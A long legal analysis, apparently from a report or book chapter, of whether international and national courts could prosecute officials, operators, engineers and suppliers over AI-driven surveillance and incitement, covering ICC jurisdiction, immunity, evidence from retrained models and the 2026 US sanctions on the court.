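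Changes to a supplier's terms of use may be more revealing than the terms themselves. In 2024, OpenAI replaced a general ban on military uses with narrower prohibitions. That is not incriminating, since most military work is lawful. But if a supplier deleted a ban on ethnic profiling a week before signing a contract with a ministry that does it, a prosecutor would want to know who asked for the change.

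### The supplier in Case A

No court is known to have convicted an AI developer of complicity in an international crime. In October 2026, *Contemporary accomplices*, published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, still treated it as an open question whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. *Cisco* comes closest because it involved alleged facial recognition, but it ended without a trial.

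The existing cases still put the supplier in Case A at legal risk, especially if he lives in France. His profit motive would not protect him there. After June he knew that the detainees' names came from his database, and he kept maintaining it. Under the 2021 *Lafarge* ruling, that would probably be enough for judges to charge him and his firm over the later detentions. In the United States, the detainees could not sue him under the Alien Tort Statute.

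His lawyers would compare him with the IG Farben directors, since cameras and databases have as many innocent uses as insecticide. That comparison works for the original sale, but not for the work order connecting the cameras to the list of flagged people, which has no innocent explanation once he knows what happens to them. The prosecutor could also get evidence more easily because the ministry does not control the firm. In the Libyan case, investigators had to wait for documents from a fallen regime, whereas here the manager's question, "Is this us?", and the answer are on the firm's own server.

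His chief technician, who wrote that answer, knew as much as he did. The Zyklon B court acquitted a technician, apparently because he had no power over deliveries, and the charges that the appeal court set aside in the Amesys case were those against the employees. If the chief technician only checked the reference numbers, he should be safe too. But if he then spent the summer keeping the alerts running, his own work helped the police, and it would matter much less that someone else had signed the contract.

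## Which courts could hear a case, and whether they could finish it

The supplier in Case A could face trial in France if he lives there, but a French court would find it much harder to try the minister who bought his software. A prosecutor needs a court with jurisdiction over each accused, as well as evidence, money and a suspect in custody.

### Territory, nationality and the Security Council

The ICC can normally try a crime only if it happened on a member state's territory or if the accused is a national of a member state. The court has 125 members, which do not include China, the United States, Russia or Israel. A non-member can accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined in 2025.

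Either the place of the crime or the nationality of the accused can give the ICC jurisdiction. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine, even though Russia is not a member. The United States objects that a treaty cannot bind the citizens of a country that never joined it. The usual answer is that an American who commits a crime in France can already be tried in French courts, and France can pass that power to an international court. This argument is convincing for private citizens but more disputed for officials, who can claim immunity in another country's courts.

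The UN Security Council can also refer a situation in any country to the ICC. It has done so twice, for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Any of the five permanent members can veto a referral, as Russia and China did over Syria in 2014, so China can block any referral of Xinjiang.

Even where the ICC has jurisdiction, it cannot take a case that a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. Wilmshurst and colleagues recount that in 2020 the prosecutor closed an examination of British soldiers' abuse of Iraqi detainees because the office could not conclude that Britain was unwilling to investigate or prosecute the abuse. This rule would rarely protect the minister in Case A, because his own government is very unlikely to charge him. It might well protect the supplier from ICC prosecution if his home country opened a case.

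### Crimes that cross a border

Myanmar is not a member of the ICC, but Bangladesh is. In September 2018 ICC judges held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of one, occurs in a member state. Deportation means forcing people across a border, so the deportation of the Rohingya was complete only when they reached Bangladesh. In November 2019 another panel authorised an investigation on that basis. The judges compared deportation with killing, in which the victim's death is part of the crime. By that reasoning, the ICC could try someone who killed a person in a member state while acting from outside it.

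The ICC has since used this route for another investigation, involving Lithuania and Belarus. Belarus is not a member, but Lithuania is, and it referred the matter in 2024, alleging that the Belarusian government had driven its opponents over the border.

Suppose the country in Case A is not an ICC member, but thousands of the minority flee to a neighbour that is, because the scoring and arrests have made life at home unbearable. A climate of coercion can be enough for deportation, even if no soldiers march people to the border. The ICC could then try the officials for deportation, and for persecution to the extent that they carried it out by driving people abroad. It could not try them for imprisoning the 12,000 who never left, although the detentions would help to prove why the others fled.

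Uyghur exiles tried a version of this argument in July 2020, alleging that Uyghurs had been forced back to China from Tajikistan and Cambodia, which are both members of the court. In December 2020 the prosecutor's office found no basis to proceed. The court had no jurisdiction over the main allegations because the camps were in China and the suspects were Chinese. The office accepted that the returns raised concerns under human rights and refugee law, but it did not think they amounted to deportation and treated them as a prelude to crimes inside China.

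That distinction seems weak, because someone whom officials force out of Tajikistan, where he lives lawfully, has been removed from a member state. Still, a successful case would have been about the removals, and the surveillance platform in Xinjiang would have been background at most. The office remained open to new evidence, and the exiles' lawyers have sent more, but the office has not opened an investigation.

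### Where a digital act takes place

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor applied the same rules to digital conduct in its draft cyber policy, treating a crime as happening both where the conduct begins and where it is completed. If a hacker in one country shuts down a hospital in another and patients die, the ICC has jurisdiction if either country is a member. The office treated this the same as firing a missile across the border. It accepted that cloud computing could place one act in several countries, but added in a footnote that a trivial link to a country would not be enough.

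Data also passes through countries that have nothing to do with a crime. The final policy keeps the draft's position that the "mere transit" of data through a member state is not enough to give the court jurisdiction. Wilmshurst and colleagues support this position because the members negotiated the court's jurisdiction as a careful compromise and would resent a broad reading of it.

Human Rights Watch (2025) also supported the position on transit but asked the office to clarify the principle behind it, including for data stored or processed in a member state. The clarification would matter in Case B if the ministry were in a non-member state but ran its language model on rented servers in Frankfurt. Generating a million messages there is more than transit, but the officials, readers and victims would all be elsewhere. ICC judges could treat generating the messages as part of the crime, but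 they would probably be reluctant to, because almost any state that rents cloud storage in Europe would then come within the court's reach.

Spyware gives a firmer link to a member state's territory. The draft cites a 2024 judgment in a suit by two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, who say Bahrain infected their laptops. The English Court of Appeal held that a person who manipulates a computer in the United Kingdom from abroad is acting in the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, a ministry that hacks the phones of exiles in a member state carries out part of its surveillance there. A persecution charge would still need a connected crime, and the police may no longer be able to reach the exiles to commit one.

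In the draft, the office also took the view that the ICC can try an accomplice abroad who helps with a crime in a member state. On that view, the court would have jurisdiction over an engineer in California who maintained the scoring model for a member state's police. The office took no position on someone in a member state who helps with a crime elsewhere, and the court has never ruled on that question. If the helper is a national of a member state, nationality alone is enough for jurisdiction.

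### Universal jurisdiction

Many national courts can try international crimes that have no link to their country, a power known as universal jurisdiction. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, about 106 states allow it for at least one such crime. Conditions vary widely. For most of these crimes, Britain limits it to its residents and service personnel. Swedish prosecutors need government approval to charge anyone with crimes committed abroad.

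Universal jurisdiction works best when the suspect has moved to the country that prosecutes. Anwar Raslan ran interrogations at a Syrian intelligence branch in Damascus and later came to Germany, in 2014. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life in prison for crimes against humanity. He resembles the operator in Case A in that both were mid-ranking officials whose work helped put people into a system of detention. The ICC could not have tried him, because Syria had not joined the Rome Statute and Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council referral.

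Argentina's courts have gone further by accepting cases with no link to the country. In August 2022, the World Uyghur Congress and another Uyghur group filed a complaint in Buenos Aires alleging genocide and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Lower courts closed the case, but in July 2024 the country's highest criminal appeal court ordered an investigation. The investigation is not known to have led to a charge or a warrant.

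A complaint about the Rohingya went further. In February 2025 an Argentine judge ordered the arrest of Min Aung Hlaing and other Myanmar officials. Because the two complaints have similar legal grounds, China's importance as a trading partner probably explains part of the difference.

Future complaints in Argentina may be harder to bring because guidelines that its prosecution service issued in 2024 call for some link to the country, such as a victim or suspect who lives there. Most Uyghur exiles live elsewhere, in Turkey, Central Asia, Europe or North America.

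### Immunity

A serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister cannot be tried in another country's courts, whatever the charge. In the leading case, which concerned propaganda, a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant in 2000 for the Congolese foreign minister, Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, over speeches that allegedly incited people to attack Tutsis in Kinshasa. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held that Belgium had broken international law just by issuing the warrant, because serving foreign ministers are immune.

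It is less clear which other ministers share this protection. British magistrates have granted it to a visiting Israeli defence minister and, in 2005, to Bo Xilai, then China's commerce minister, when Falun Gong supporters accused him of torture. The minister in Case A would ask for the same protection.

Other officials, and leaders who have left office, have only functional immunity, which covers what they did as part of their job. States disagree on whether it applies to international crimes. In July 2025 France's Court of Cassation held that it does not apply to the gravest ones. On the same day it annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he was still Syria's president when the judges issued it. In Case A, the supplier has no immunity. If other courts follow the French ruling, the operator and the engineer have none either, and the minister has none after he leaves office.

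Immunity does not prevent the ICC from trying anyone, even a serving president. Its judges hold that member states must arrest a serving president wanted by the court, although some governments disagree. Mongolia let Putin visit in September 2024 without arresting him, and the judges found that it had breached its duty to do so.

### The planned treaty on crimes against humanity

Treaties oblige states to punish genocide and the worst war crimes, but no such treaty covers crimes against humanity. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to negotiate one at conferences in 2028 and 2029. A preparatory committee first met in January 2026 and is due to meet again in April 2027.

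The starting text is a set of draft articles that the International Law Commission finished in 2019. Under these, a member state that finds a suspect on its territory would have to prosecute or extradite him, even if the crime happened in a country that had not joined. If police in a member state found the operator from Case A there on holiday, the state could no longer let him go home without prosecuting him.

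The draft contains nothing about technology. It would require states to make companies liable, where appropriate and subject to their own law. That liability could be criminal, civil or administrative, so a state could comply by fining a supplier. The draft would still go further than the Rome Statute on company liability.

The draft has a drawback for surveillance cases because it requires persecution to be connected to another crime against humanity, leaving out the Statute's alternative link to genocide or war crimes. Negotiators could restore that link or drop the requirement altogether, as the *Kupreškić* judges thought customary law already had. Either way, the treaty is unlikely to be in force before the 2030s and would not apply to earlier conduct.

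### Choosing a case

In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, in which ten people died, partly because the case was not grave enough. Case A, with 12,000 detainees, would easily be grave enough, and so would Case B if crowds kill 300 people.

The prosecutor weighs even a grave case against everything else the office could pursue, including the wars in Ukraine and Darfur, with their thousands of dead. The office also concentrates on those most responsible, which might exclude the engineer, although under the final cyber policy formal rank does not decide who is most responsible. Wilmshurst and colleagues expect that, in the medium term at least, the office will look at digital conduct mainly when it accompanies or facilitates physical crimes. That would make the office more likely to pursue Case A, in which the police lock people up, than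 a case about surveillance alone.

The ICC's budget limits how many cases it can take. The court had about €195 million for 2025 to pay for its judges, investigators, defence lawyers and detention centre. From its opening in 2002 to the end of 2025, it convicted nine people of core crimes.

### Getting the records

The ICC prosecutor has no police force and cannot issue a search warrant or a subpoena, so the office has to ask states to collect evidence. ICC member states must cooperate, though they may refuse on national security grounds. In Case A, the ministry would surely claim that the platform's records are national security secrets.

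Companies, many of them American, would hold much of the remaining evidence. US law bars American providers from giving the contents of stored messages directly to most foreign governments. A formal request between governments can take months or years. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their police ask the companies directly, but the ICC has no such agreement.

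Wilmshurst and colleagues describe a way round this. Most large American technology companies have subsidiaries in Ireland, an ICC member, so the ICC prosecutor can ask the Irish authorities to seek a court order there. European rules that took effect on 18 August 2026 may also help. They allow a prosecutor in one EU country to order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, and the prosecutor's country could then pass the data to the ICC.

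Prosecutors also have to connect an account with a person. Even if they prove that a laptop in the ministry sent the messages in Case B, they still have to prove who was using it. The office admits that it lacks some of the expertise for this work and that its core budget does not routinely pay for it. CircleID reports that the office plans to rely on experts on loan, consultants and outside laboratories.

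### A model that no longer exists

AI systems create a problem of proof that older kinds of evidence do not. If the ministry retrains its scoring model every month, the version that flagged a man in May will probably be gone by December. To reproduce his score, an expert would need the May model, the code around it, the threshold in force that week and the man's records as they stood then. If any of these has changed, the new score proves little about the original one.

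The prosecutor often doesn't need the model, because the list of flags, the police orders and the arrest dates show that the platform's output led to detention, however the model produced it. The version in use at the time matters more when a defendant says he did not know it singled out the minority, or when nobody ever entered an ethnicity. Experts would then want to run thousands of test records through it and see whose scores rose.

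Language models are harder to test because the same request can produce different text each time. An expert who reran the ministry's instruction could not expect to get the message that a killer read, so the prosecutor would need logs or the recipients' phones to recover it. The expert could run the instruction 10,000 times and count how often a call to kill appears, which would help to show what the operator could expect. But that requires the same version of the model, and commercial suppliers regularly withdraw old versions.

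The remedy is for the prosecutor to ask early that the model be kept. The final policy provides for voluntary preservation requests and for compulsory ones through member states, and the office treats deliberate destruction of evidence as an offence against the court's work. A supplier who overwrites an old model on schedule commits no offence, but he probably does if the prosecutor has already asked him to keep it. Storing one more copy costs very little. However, the prosecutor must know about the model in time, and complaints often arrive years after the events.

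### Fakes and privacy

AI also makes evidence easier to forge. A government could leak a false list of detainees, wait for the prosecutor to rely on it, and then expose the forgery. Defendants can also dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. The ICC's rules on evidence are flexible, and its judges have used online material. YouTube videos helped convict Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi in 2016 of destroying shrines in Timbuktu. Execution footage posted online supported a 2017 warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, who died before anyone arrested him.

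Prosecutors protect themselves by corroborating such material. In Case A, they could check a leaked list against relatives' testimony, satellite images of the prisons and the supplier's own logs. A forger would have to fake all of these consistently. In the Bemba witness-bribery case, the defence objected that nobody had properly verified photographs from Facebook, but the judges found that other evidence established the same facts.

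The ICC's first conviction involving AI could be for tampering with the court's evidence, for example with deepfakes. Wilmshurst and colleagues think this may be simpler to prosecute than a complex cyber operation. Such offences also have no gravity threshold.

Privacy law also limits investigators. ARTICLE 19 warned in its comments on the draft policy that governments had breached human rights in the name of fighting cybercrime, including through data collection and evidence-sharing. A prosecutor in Case B who asked for the feeds of all 5 million recipients would be assembling a file on a whole population, much as the ministry did in Case A. Asking for the feeds of the known killers in a few towns would be more defensible and more useful.

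Evidence from an unlawful search is not automatically excluded. In 2009 the judges trying Thomas Lubanga found that a search in Congo had violated the right to privacy, but they still admitted the documents. Security is also a concern, because a leak of the platform's records from The Hague would expose the same people again. Hackers breached the ICC's systems in 2023, and the court reported another sophisticated attack in 2025.

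### The American sanctions

From February 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, his deputies and a growing number of judges, including Kimberly Prost, whose broad reading of the connection requirement prevailed in *Al Hassan*. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself.

Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the new sanctions cut the ICC off from American financial services, American technology companies and the use of dollars. American companies and individuals have six months, until about 9 April 2027, to end their dealings with the court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple "its ability to operate against us". Tomoko Akane, the court's president, replied that it would continue to carry out its mandate in full.

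Three ICC judges were already suing the US government over the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The court's member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). On 7 December 2026 they unanimously approved terms for talks with Washington, van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*. The EU could also take what the Dutch foreign minister called the "nuclear option" and use its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions.

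The court depends on American technology more than most institutions its size. In January 2024 the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2024) said it planned to consolidate its data in the cloud and use AI on it, and thanked Microsoft for its partnership. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the first sanctions, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court. That autumn the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026) covers an initiative called "Operation Tech Autonomy", so the court had begun working to reduce its dependence by June 2026.

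Replacing office software is fairly easy, but it is much harder to move years of video, phone data and witness statements out of an American company's cloud while keeping a complete record of who handled them. A defence lawyer would look for any gap in that record.

A case about AI would be affected more than most. A murder trial can rely on witnesses and exhumations, but Case B depends on feeds, logs and model versions that American companies may hold. After April, such a company would risk penalties for helping the court. The Irish route might survive, because the subsidiary would be obeying an Irish court and dealing with Irish police. Lawyers would argue over whether that counts as helping the ICC, and many companies would refuse to cooperate until the question was settled.

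### Arrests

The ICC can confirm charges against a fugitive, as it did in 2025 with the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony, twenty years after issuing a warrant for his arrest. But it cannot hold a trial without the accused, so Kony's case cannot go further unless he is caught.

By the end of 2025, ICC judges had issued about 60 public warrants. Around 30 of the people named were still free, and others had died. Suspects who reach The Hague often arrive late. The court issued a warrant for Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Darfur militia leader, in 2007, but he did not come into custody until 2020 and was convicted in 2025.

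Arrests usually follow a change in the suspect's circumstances, such as losing power or entering another country. The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, while the court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal. In March 2025, after Duterte had left office and fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him in Manila and put him on a plane to The Hague. German police arrested Khaled El Hishri, the senior figure at Mitiga Prison, in Germany, and Parliamentarians for Global Action records his surrender to the ICC in December 2025.

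### Is prosecution realistic?

The governments with the most advanced surveillance systems are arguably the hardest to prosecute. China is not a member of the ICC, can veto a Security Council referral, and is powerful enough to make smaller states hesitate to act against it. The ICC's survival is under threat. It has convicted nine people of core crimes in more than 20 years and has never tried a case in which software was central. A serving Chinese or American official will almost certainly not stand trial in The Hague over an AI system in the next few years.

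That is a narrow test, though, because officials retire, defect and travel, and governments fall. The ICC has no time limit for prosecuting its crimes, and many countries have abolished theirs for the same crimes. A warrant also has effects before any arrest. In 2023 Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg because South Africa, as an ICC member, would have been obliged to arrest him. The effect is modest and did not stop the war, but a police official with a house in Spain or a son at a university in Canada has more to lose from a warrant than a head of state does.

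Suppliers are the most exposed to prosecution. They live in countries with working courts, have no immunity, and own assets that a judge can seize. Cases over surveillance equipment have been slow and have produced no known conviction. But a government that needs European cameras, American chips or foreign cloud services has to buy from people who can be charged, and those people can refuse to sell. Prosecuting suppliers can therefore help prevent abuses in a way that a warrant for a minister cannot.

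This argument weakens as countries build their own systems. Chinese police buy most of their surveillance equipment from Chinese companies, and a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers needs no foreign supplier once it has the hardware. For those governments, the realistic prospects are trials of officials who leave the country and perhaps wider prosecutions after a change of regime.

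### Cases A and B in a member state

If everything happens in a country that belongs to the ICC, the court has jurisdiction over all four people in both cases, whatever their nationality. In Case A the prosecutor would probably seek warrants for the minister and the operator, and leave the supplier to his home courts.

In the closest scenario that Wilmshurst and colleagues consider, a commander uses AI facial recognition to track hundreds of journalists and activists, then orders his troops over an encrypted app to kill them. They conclude that jurisdiction is simple and evidence is the difficulty. The same is true of Case A, because the ministry would refuse to hand over the platform and the investigation would have to rely on former detainees, defectors and the supplier's files.

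Case B would be harder to finish. Proving that the messages led to particular killings requires records from the platform, and if the platform is American, the sanctions would make them hard to get. Prosecutors might have to rely on phones that witnesses and suspects hand over, which could provide enough evidence for one or two of the 12 towns. In both cases the minister is likely to stay in his own country while his party governs.

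### Cases A and B in a non-member state

Now suppose that the country has not joined the ICC and a permanent member of the Security Council protects it. The supplier is a German national living in Germany. The ICC has no jurisdiction over the detentions as such, but it has jurisdiction over the supplier because of his nationality. Of the four, he is the only one the court could clearly try. It would be odd for the court to try the man who sold the software when it could not try the man who ordered the arrests.

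If any country acted, Germany would probably be first. German law covers crimes against humanity wherever they happen, and police could search the supplier's office without the ministry's help. The court would still have to find that crimes against humanity took place in a country that would not admit its investigators, so it would need exiles to testify. German courts have done this for Syria. The firm itself could face only a fine.

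If members of the minority flee to a neighbouring member state, the ICC could pursue the minister for deportation. In Case B, messages telling readers to drive the minority out are usually not incitement to genocide, but they are good evidence of instigating deportation, the crime that would bring the case before the court. Vojislav Šešelj was convicted for words of that kind.

| Person | Country is an ICC member | Country is not a member, supplier is German |
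|---|---|---|
| Minister | ICC, if someone arrests him | ICC only if people flee to a member state; national courts once he leaves office and travels |
| Operator | ICC, or a national court if he moves abroad | National court if he moves abroad |
| Engineer | ICC in theory, more likely a national court if he moves abroad | National court if he moves abroad |
| Supplier | German court first, ICC if Germany does nothing | German court first, ICC on the basis of nationality |

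The supplier and anyone involved who emigrates are therefore the most likely defendants, which is unfair in one sense, since the minister did more. The engineer who seeks asylum in Europe also knows about the thresholds, the meetings and the people who gave the orders. A prosecutor might reasonably charge him, or might prefer to use him as a witness against a minister whom nobody can yet arrest.
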